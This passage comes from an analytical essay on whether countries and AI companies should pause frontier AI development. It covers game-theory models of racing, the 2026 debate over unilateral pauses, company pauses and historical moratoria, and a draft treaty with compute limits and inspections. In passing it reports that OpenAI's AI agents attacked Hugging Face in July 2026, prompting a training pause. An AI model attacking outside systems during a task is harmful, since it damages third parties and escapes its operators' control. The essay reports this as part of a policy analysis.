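In the paper's model, two countries each choose whether to race or pause. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, but there is no risk if the winner paused. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms each country by C, which can be greater than 1. Racing also makes a country faster. If the two are equally capable and only one races, the one that pauses wins about 18 per cent of the time when σ, the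 paper's measure of technological uncertainty, is 0.1.

For a country level with its rival, pausing is the best reply to a pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1,

and the best reply to racing if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × 0.5 − 1.

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not hostility. For unequal countries, the 0.5 becomes the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The table gives the results for W = 1 and σ = 0.1. A country ahead by 0.1 in capability wins 73 per cent of the time when both make the same choice.

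| Position of the country | Smallest C at which it pauses if its rival pauses | Smallest C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Ahead by 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Behind by 0.1 | 2.8 | 13.4 |

When W is 1, a government would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 1/(1 + C) to turn a certain defeat into a certain victory. That limit is about 10 per cent for a government with C at 8.9 and about 38 per cent for one with C at 1.6. So on these assumptions, a government level with its rival should stop alone if it would refuse a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe even to avoid certain defeat.

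The leader needs less reason to stop than the laggard because it will probably win anyway, so its own precautions matter more. If C is 5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead will pause whatever its rival does. The laggard would not pause first, but it prefers to pause once the leader has. If the lead is 0.3, the leader pauses at any C, but the laggard keeps racing unless C is at least 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call the outcome in which only the leader pauses "Subversion", because the laggard takes advantage of the leader's caution.

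The thresholds depend on the other inputs. For equal countries, reducing W to 0.7 lowers them to 0.8 for pausing together and 5.9 for pausing alone. Doubling σ lowers them to 0.8 for pausing together and 2.2 for pausing alone. Reducing the risk of racing from 15 to 5 per cent raises the threshold for pausing together to 2.9 but lowers the one for pausing alone to 5.2, because in this model a country that takes less risk also gains less speed.

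The RAND researchers and Roussel's team agree that a large enough danger makes stopping together stable. They disagree about stopping alone because they make different assumptions about what it achieves. In RAND's model, one country's restraint does not reduce the danger while the other accelerates. In Roussel's, a country that pauses might still win safely, so pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent when the countries are equal.

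That also limits how far Roussel's result applies to a ban. A country that has prohibited superintelligence has no chance of building it first. If pausing removed any chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe would stay at 15 per cent in this model and stopping alone would never be worthwhile. The case for a strict unilateral ban therefore depends on another reason to expect less danger, such as a rival that hurries less or loses the leader's help.

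A leader could instead offer its rival something to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, proposes sharing technology. Payments would not work, because the leader would stop making regular ones once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard could take a single large one and keep racing. Sharing some discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the agreement.

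When the rewards for winning are high, such a bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager compare it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have, though alliances as well as the treaty helped keep the number down. For AI, the bargain would leave one country still developing the technology, so it would appeal more to people who trust that country than to people who think nobody could control superintelligence.

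### One game with three outcomes

A simpler game shows how much a country's best choice depends on the danger that each additional racer adds. Two countries each choose whether to race or stop. In this example, which uses invented values, a country gets 0 from a catastrophe, 40 if its rival wins safely, 100 if it wins safely itself, and 75 if both stop. If only one country races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each wins half the time, for an average of 70.

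| Chance of catastrophe if both race / if one races | Both race | Stop alone | Race alone | Both stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 20% | 49 | 32 | 80 | 75 | Racing is best whatever the rival does |
| 70% / 60% | 21 | 16 | 40 | 75 | Each does best by doing what the other does |
| 80% / 60% | 14 | 16 | 40 | 75 | Stopping is best whatever the rival does |

If the chance of disaster is 30 per cent when both countries race and 20 per cent when only one does, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 80 rather than 75 if the rival stops, and 49 rather than 32 if the rival races. If the chances are 70 and 60 per cent, a country no longer gains by breaking a joint stop, but it still does worse by stopping alone than by racing too. If they are 80 and 60 per cent, a country whose rival is racing does better to stop and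 let the rival win.

On these values, stopping together is stable once the danger from a single racer is above 25 per cent. The condition for stopping alone is different. If q₂ is the chance of catastrophe when both race and q₁ the chance when one does, stopping alone pays if

40(1 − q₁) > 70(1 − q₂).

A country is better off stopping alone only if the chance of avoiding catastrophe with two racers is less than four-sevenths of the chance with one. This may not hold even when the danger is very high. If the chance of catastrophe were 95 per cent with two racers and 94 per cent with one, a country would expect a payoff of 3.5 from racing and 2.4 from stopping alone, so it would race. It would have almost nothing to lose by racing, since stopping would hardly change the risk.

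This is the problem of displaced activity again, since q₁ would be close to q₂ if foreign developers took over most of the work that a ban ended.

The values are also fairly favourable to racing. A government with these preferences would accept up to a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe to be sure of winning a race it would otherwise be sure to lose, which is far more risk than many people would accept.

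### When governments disagree about the danger

The RAND researchers assume that both governments see the same risks, and acknowledge that different perceptions would change the result. If the American government believes the chances are 70 and 60 per cent, and the Chinese government believes they are 30 and 20, China will race whatever the United States does. The American government would like both to stop, but it expects a payoff of 21 from racing and 16 from stopping alone, so it will race too. If the American government instead believed the chances were 80 and 60 per cent, it would stop and China would continue.

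Two governments can end up in the same race even when they agree about the risks. If each privately believes in the 70 and 60 per cent chances but thinks the other is less worried, each expects the other to race and races in response. Convincing evidence that both can see would help. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information concerns capabilities, so a government that wanted a joint stop might share what it knew about accidents without revealing how advanced its models were. Keeping these two kinds of information separate would be harder once inspectors started checking compliance.

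Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger. They cite the 2023 open letter, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes governments have founded since. Most of this evidence shows concern rather than willingness to stop, and opinion in Washington has not moved in one direction. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that President Trump has dismissed AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership.

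Governments may also disagree about whether they are racing for the same thing. A reader commenting on *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about Roussel's model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that China mainly wants to spread cheap models through its industry. If so, the United States could stop building superintelligence without handing it to China. But Alibaba's stated plans suggest that at least part of Chinese industry wants more, and a government's aims could change if its main rival withdrew.

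### What winning is worth

The value of winning depends on how long the winner's advantage lasts. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND report, models a leading and a following economy after AGI arrives. The leader has better technology, uses it more widely and owns more hardware. Imitation and wear gradually reduce these advantages. But better technology encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the technology, and the leader's extra income pays for more hardware.

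In the simplest version of the model, without hardware limits, leads in technology and use both fade if the product of their decay rates exceeds the product of the two feedback strengths. If each lead would fade by 20 per cent a year on its own, the product of the decay rates is 0.04. With feedback strengths of 0.1 each, their product is 0.01 and the leader's advantage disappears. With strengths of 0.3 each, it is 0.09 and the advantage keeps growing. Self-improving AI could also produce lasting dominance, but is not required for it.

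Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with head starts of three months to two years and found that both outcomes were possible across a wide range of assumptions. The most important feedbacks have no historical precedent, so the simulations cannot show which outcome is more likely. They suggest that a follower can change the result much more easily while the gap is small. A country that fears permanent defeat therefore has a reason to hurry early and is harder to persuade to stop.

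The next table repeats the three games with different values for winning. If leads fade, a country might value its own win at 80 and a rival's at 60. If leads last, it might value a rival's win at only 10.

| Own win / rival's win | 30% / 20% | 70% / 60% | 80% / 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 60, leads fade | Do what the rival does | Stop | Stop |
| 100 / 40, as before | Race | Do what the rival does | Stop |
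| 100 / 10, leads last | Race | Do what the rival does | Do what the rival does |

If a lead in AI fades, stopping becomes attractive at lower levels of danger. If the lead lasts, a country has no reason to stop alone even at danger levels of 80 and 60 per cent, although stopping together remains stable. Sytsma's model leaves out misuse and loss of control, so it can help estimate how much a safe win is worth but not how likely one is.

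Winning the race might also be worth less than supporters of racing expect. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States had to reach superintelligence first, partly to prevent lasting totalitarian rule. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls that fear reasonable but points out that an American monopoly could help would-be dictators in the United States. It also questions the assumptions that China would not start a preventive war to stop the United States from getting there first, and that China would then accept American terms or could be disarmed without unacceptable losses.

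Suppose victory has a 30 per cent chance of leading to war or dictatorship, which would make it worth 10 instead of 100. A win is then worth 73 on average. Even if the chance of catastrophe is only 30 per cent when both countries race and 20 per cent when one races alone, a country racing alone would expect about 58, less than the 75 it gets from a joint stop. The prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game without any change in the danger from AI itself. However, a Chinese victory could also lead to war or dictatorship, and this could make the American government more anxious to prevent one.

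### Giving up regulation to win

Some governments and companies want to develop AI faster by removing safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri rejects the three assumptions behind it: that a faster country gains a lasting lead, that regulation slows development considerably, and that the lead makes the country safer.

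He argues that leads do not last because AI spreads quickly, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. That is weak evidence of how much time separates them, since models can score almost equally on a test that has become too easy for both. If leads are short, deregulation gains little, but a country that stops may also not stay ahead for long.

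Abiri's claim that regulation need not slow innovation rests largely on examples from other industries. He says that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But Europe's privacy law seems to have reduced venture investment, at least at first. His argument supports well-designed rules for permitted work, but not the claim that a ban would do little economic harm, because a ban ends the work it covers.

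His argument about security is stronger. Rules that require companies to label AI-generated material, or to screen orders for synthetic DNA, protect a country against disinformation and biological weapons even if its rivals have no such rules. Removing these rules to gain a few months would weaken its defences immediately. For AGI, he expects competition to push countries into deploying systems they cannot control.

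In the game with catastrophe chances of 30 and 20 per cent, a faster pace can justify only a little extra danger. When both countries race, each has an expected payoff of 49. If one country removes its safety rules and so raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, it gains only if the chance of catastrophe rises from 30 per cent to no more than about 35.5 per cent.

If each country's deregulation adds five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, both have a reason to deregulate. The first to do so raises its expected payoff from 49 to 49.4. Its rival can then expect 42 if it follows, or 41.6 if it keeps its rules. Once both have deregulated, neither has gained an advantage, the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent, and each country's expected payoff has fallen from 49 to 42.

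## Whether stopping first leads others to stop

The games in the previous section treat each government's beliefs as fixed. But a country or company that stops first may change its rivals' beliefs and lead them to stop too, starting a joint pause that might never have begun if everyone had waited. Its rivals may instead use the time to overtake it, in which case it will have given up its lead for little benefit.

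### How restraint could spread, or fail to

A warning about AI is easy to issue, so a rival can dismiss it as propaganda. A pause that requires sacrifice is better evidence that the warning is sincere. Suppose the Chinese government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that American leaders really believe AI could escape human control. If sincere leaders would stop half the time and insincere ones only 5 per cent of the time, seeing the United States stop should raise that estimate to 81 per cent. If stopping required so little sacrifice that insincere leaders would do it 40 per cent of the time, the estimate would rise only to 35 per cent. Lifland wants an early American pause partly to show China that the United States is serious before negotiating.

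Stopping also removes a rival's fear of losing the race. This matters most in a coordination game, because in a prisoner's dilemma the rival would still gain by continuing to develop AI.

A company can also set a standard that others feel pressure to meet, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes this idea. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same.

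Restraint in one place lets campaigners elsewhere demand the same. In March 2026 the group StopTheRace.ai planned a protest outside AI companies' offices to ask each company to promise to stop if every other company in the world did. It left out Google DeepMind because Demis Hassabis had already informally agreed to something similar, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*.

Stopping first can also have the opposite effect, with rivals using the pause to get ahead. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Even if all of them would like a slowdown, none wants to go first. When Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development in June 2026, it warned that unilateral slowdowns could make everyone less safe if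 less cautious developers kept going (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles*, 2026).

Companies can also loosen their standards in response to one another. As Rodriguez recounts, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it adopted a policy of pausing only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under rules like these, one careless company can lower the standard for the whole industry. Companies could also spread caution this way if they promised to match any rival that was more careful.

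### The dispute over "SURA"

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, started a public argument among people who all think advanced AI could be catastrophic. His post "Against SURA" criticized the position "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Under his definition, which Zvi quotes, companies that take the danger seriously must stop regardless of what their rivals do, their employees should quit, and countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others continue. Alexander objects that people who ask for this have no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway.

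Alexander also wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doesn't expect to get one. His fallback is Plan C, which Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) breaks into four steps. First, the companies most concerned with alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values) widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then concentrate on making one system as safe as possible, and release it just before the less careful companies catch up. A company that stops now can't take part in this plan.

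Much of the disagreement is factual. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent, and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90 per cent of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months. Lifland thinks solving alignment would take many years. Zvi, who is less certain, agrees that Plan A will probably fail and that many of the good outcomes would come from Plan C, but he sees several places where Plan C might have a 90 per cent or higher chance of failing.

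Alexander and Zvi also disagree about whether stopping first would make a joint pause more likely. According to Zvi, Alexander thinks SURA would make one less likely. Zvi thinks moderate versions would help, and might improve Plan C, because they raise awareness of the danger. Neither seems to have put a number on the effect. A participant in an online discussion, *isn't your squiggle model talking about whether racing is good*, asked for such an estimate and gave three percentage points as an example.

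Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on these estimates. Let g be the chance of a joint pause if nobody stops first, and d the amount by which stopping first raises it. Let a be the chance that things go well after a joint pause, and r the chance that they go well in a race that includes the cautious company. If that company stops and the race continues, the chance falls by k. Stopping first is then the better choice if

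d > (1 − g)k/(a − r + k).

The table shows the smallest d that satisfies this when g is 5 per cent and a is 95 per cent. An r of 75 per cent is close to what Alexander's overall estimate implies.

| Chance that a race goes well (r) | Needed if stopping costs 5 points (k) | Needed if stopping costs 1 point (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 19 points | 4.5 points |
| 30% | 6.8 points | 1.4 points |

An increase of three points would justify stopping first only in the last case, where the race is likely to end badly and the cautious company loses little by stopping. Someone as optimistic about the race as Alexander would need to believe that one company's example could influence others a great deal, while a pessimist can support stopping even if they expect it to persuade hardly anyone.

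Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Vitalik, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he says he learned partly from Alexander. He thinks Plan C fails this test because it rests on the same reasoning as that of anyone who wants to build powerful AI before the bad guys do. This reasoning also creates a practical problem. If every developer considers itself the careful one, each has a reason to keep racing, and none will seem trustworthy to the others when the time comes to pause.

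Alexander replied with analogies, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander would like countries to avoid war, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally. He would also like a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, but he would not ask one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed. Pace responds with an analogy in which a government discovers that drug cartels are arming for a coup, and then that a second militia is arming to stage one first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace doubts that the government should reward the second militia for its better intentions.

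These analogies rest on different assumptions about AI. Ukraine's army protects Ukraine, so it makes sense to keep it while an enemy is attacking. Pace's militia endangers the people it claims to protect, even if it means well. Which comparison fits depends on whether a careful company could control superintelligence, so the moral argument partly depends on the factual one. Zvi still sees a difference of principle. He rejects the defence that somebody else will build the dangerous thing anyway, though he accepts that a large enough benefit could justify doing something wrong.

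### Pausing with a way back

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company would announce that it had stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller experiments aimed at new capabilities. It would move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If its pause did not lead others to stop, the company would resume training.

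A conditional pause removes much of Alexander's objection, because the company keeps its researchers and chips and can return to Plan C having lost only the time it paused. In the table, this moves the company towards the right-hand column. Rivals also have less to gain by ignoring the pause, because they cannot expect the company to stay out of the race for good.

Alexander would most like a global pause and, failing that, a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies. Irving disagrees with him about how easy it is to get companies to promise to stop if others do. Irving argues that getting this promise is not necessarily easier than getting a company to stop first, even though it seems like a smaller commitment. A company that stops first can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, whereas one that has promised to follow must judge whether its rivals have really stopped,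 and companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

Irving's plan has the same difficulty later, when the company has to decide whether enough rivals have joined. Suppose Google postponed one large training run but continued its other research, while xAI did nothing. The company could reasonably call that a partial success and wait, or a failure and resume. It would be under commercial pressure to resume, and its rivals would know that. A deadline and a published list of what counts as joining would make the offer clearer, though rivals who disliked the terms could wait for the deadline to pass.

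The pause also has to be short compared with the company's lead. In comments reported by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, a six-week pause uses up about half of it. A country could pause for longer than a company, because the gap between the United States and China is larger.

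### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI was the first large developer to pause in the summer of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, a pause it announced on 18 August. According to its own account, *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Its rivals did not do the same. 9to5Mac reported that xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek released a test version of a new model on 21 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Rodriguez says the outside testers had told the company they could not determine whether the model was safe.

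Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). In it, he said that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and because he thought a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He urged every developer to act as if the attack had been its own failure. The essay linked to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and used the same phrase for its goal.

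The essay proposed three steps, but Anthropic took only the first on its own. It promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as employees and can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and the third was for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Neither required Anthropic to slow down before others did, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

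OpenAI promised to match the evaluator commitment, which is the clearest case in 2026 of one company's promise leading another to make the same one. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI, but agreeing with an essay is a much smaller step than admitting inspectors. On 29 September xAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord, which Amodei says advocated similar steps. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators in, but Zvi says neither gives them the full access of an employee, partly to protect its intellectual property.

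No rival seems to have followed OpenAI's next pause. The Associated Press reported that by 25 September OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models because of further incidents. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A Google executive had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, so a belief that the technology had stalled doesn't explain why Google continued. Zvi's *AI #194* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by 12 November. A week later, his *AI #195* listed two new OpenAI models and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max.

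These releases do not show that OpenAI's pauses made its rivals speed up. Developers prepare a model for months, so the rivals would probably have released most of these models anyway. OpenAI had also paused because of problems with its own agents, so other companies could easily think the pause did not apply to them. The record is better evidence against the idea that stopping first leads others to stop than for the idea that it makes them speed up.

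On 30 November Amodei announced restraints that went further. Anthropic had postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. It put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better. It also barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later ones for 14 days, except in safety work.

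UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. This resembles Irving's plan, but Anthropic continued its smaller experiments and did not tie the length of the delay to what rivals did.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". Lifland's group estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Both judgements can be right, since a six-week delay can greatly affect a company's sales while barely slowing its research. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the rule would delay the full automation of that research by about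 two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, it estimates delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

The delay is also a weaker signal than it might have been, because Anthropic announced it when waiting was unusually easy. The announcement came less than three weeks after Anthropic released its strongest model and 11 days after a stock-market listing that raised $81.3 billion. Amodei combined it with a call for laws that would bind his competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, accused him of wanting rules that would let established companies shut out new ones. The Chinese state press had dismissed the first essay in similar terms.

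OpenAI responded within hours but did not announce a delay. According to UA.News, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that in the same week OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text, and suggested using this measure to track and pace progress. A shared measure could make a later agreement easier, but it does not slow anyone down. By early December no other company appeared to have adopted the 14-day rule or postponed a training run in response. It was too early to expect much, since a company would need weeks to reorganise its research.

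Google's position remains the least clear. In *Special Report*, Shapira describes a commentator who wrote that he would press a "magic button" for a coordinated slowdown. A policy lead at Google DeepMind replied with a mocking picture of a pause campaigner being held at gunpoint. This was one employee's joke, but it suggests that Hassabis's support for a joint pause is not yet company policy.

Governments have done less than the companies. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither had slowed AI through regulation by November, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. If Chinese developers slowed down after an American pause, it would be hard to tell whether the example had persuaded them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to expect some slowing simply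 because they would have less to copy.

So far, companies have matched a competitor's promise to be more open, but not a promise to slow down. This is probably because a delay can lose them customers, while dealing with evaluators is only inconvenient. Amodei does not think setting an example is enough and wants Congress to make the rules compulsory.

### Three times a government stopped first

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stockpile, whatever other countries did. The country gave up little, because his advisers thought the weapons slow and unpredictable, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Britain had already proposed a treaty that covered only biological weapons. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but it dropped that condition in 1971, and the Biological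 Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's claim to have ended the American programme and thought the Americans had merely hidden their work better. The United States had stopped, but the convention provided for no routine inspections, and the people running the Soviet programme had no way to confirm that it had.

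In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and would extend the pause if the United States also stopped. This was much like the conditional pause that Irving describes. The Reagan administration refused, saying that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of its own, and that nobody could adequately verify a ban. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after almost 19 months.

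The moratorium still had some influence in the United States, where it strengthened the case for restraint but did not persuade the government to stop testing. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding most nuclear tests for a year, though the measure did not become law. That summer the Soviet Union also allowed American seismologists to set up instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan, under an agreement between an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. This weakened the argument that verification was impossible.

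In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another moratorium on nuclear testing, this time for a year, and Russia continued it after the Soviet Union collapsed. France suspended its tests in April 1992. The U.S. Congress then passed a nine-month moratorium, and President Bush opposed it but signed it into law that October. The law allowed a limited number of tests after the nine months and prohibited testing from October 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993, so the United States never carried out the tests the law allowed.

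The Soviet offers of 1985 and 1991 were similar, so the different results mostly reflect changes in the United States. In 1985 the United States was designing new warheads to use against the Soviet Union. By 1992 the Soviet Union had dissolved, and many members of Congress saw little need for new designs. They could also point to years of progress on verification, some of it begun during the first moratorium. The Soviet and French examples probably helped supporters of the American law win votes, but it is hard to say whether Congress would have acted without them.

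Even in the successful case, stopping first led only one rival to stop nuclear testing before a treaty was nearly ready. China continued testing until July 1996, and France resumed for a few months in 1995 and 1996.

The 1985 case is probably the closest of the three to AI. Frontier models are valuable to armies and companies, whereas the biological weapons that Nixon gave up had little military value to the United States. The American and Chinese governments also distrust each other, and each can argue that it needs the technology more if the other might be cheating. Cheating would be harder to detect than in 1985, because a training run inside a data centre doesn't set off instruments thousands of kilometres away as a nuclear explosion does. Judging by these points, a country that stopped AI development today should expect the other side to refuse to follow at first, unless an accident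 or a new government changed that side's view of the danger.

The 19 months without tests did not threaten the Soviet Union's ability to deter an attack, because it already had thousands of working warheads. If the United States stopped frontier training for as long, Chinese developers would probably overtake it even at half their normal speed. An American government that wanted to wait as long as Gorbachev did would therefore have to accept losing the lead, unless Chinese developers slowed down by more than half.

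## What a coordinated ban needs to hold

Even if stopping first persuades a rival to sign a joint ban, the rival may cheat, as the Soviet Union did after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Members need ways to check on one another and reasons to stay in. They also need to keep the banned work from moving to countries that never joined.

### A complete draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has published one of the most detailed designs for such a ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty article by article. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. In a later conference version, Scher and colleagues present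 the treaty as one way to carry out the prohibition that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for.

The United States and China would be the first two members of an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body under the Council would coordinate the monitoring. In an emergency, its director could change the limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

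The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Ten thousand H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their peak would reach that limit in about three days. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not use more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

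By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They point out that earlier treaties also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

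Limits on training require control of the chips. Members would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Running at a realistic speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

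Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from the use of existing models. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a model does, so slow cables between chips would allow ordinary use but prevent large training runs. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the work an operator had declared. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Secure chips that report their own activity might eventually replace permanent inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect good ones to take two to five years to develop.

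The draft assumed in 2025 that existing models were not obviously good enough at AI research for their ordinary use to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. That already looks doubtful, because METR's study of Anthropic has since attributed most of a recent acceleration to AI doing AI research. Inspectors might therefore have to check what running models are working on, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be.

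### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

A limit on training operations restricts capability only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, after t years, a training run at a fixed limit of T operations will produce a model as capable as one trained with T × 3^t operations using today's methods.

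The table applies this to the draft's limit of 10^24. The last column assumes that restrictions on research cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, an illustrative figure.

| Years after the limit takes effect | Equivalent run with today's methods, threefold yearly improvement | Equivalent run, 1.3-fold yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
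| 10 | 5.9 × 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

The technical body could keep lowering the limit instead. If it had to cut the limit threefold each year, the limit would fall from 10^24 to 10^22, the level below which developers need no permission, in a little over four years. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

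Progress can also come in jumps. The same 2024 study estimates that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the average rate. Inspectors might learn of the next such invention only after somebody has used it.

For these reasons the draft also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

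Checking compliance with limits on research is much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did from 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers would be very difficult to find. The limits on computing power would therefore be only as effective as the limits on research, which are probably the weakest part of the design.

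### Finding hidden chips

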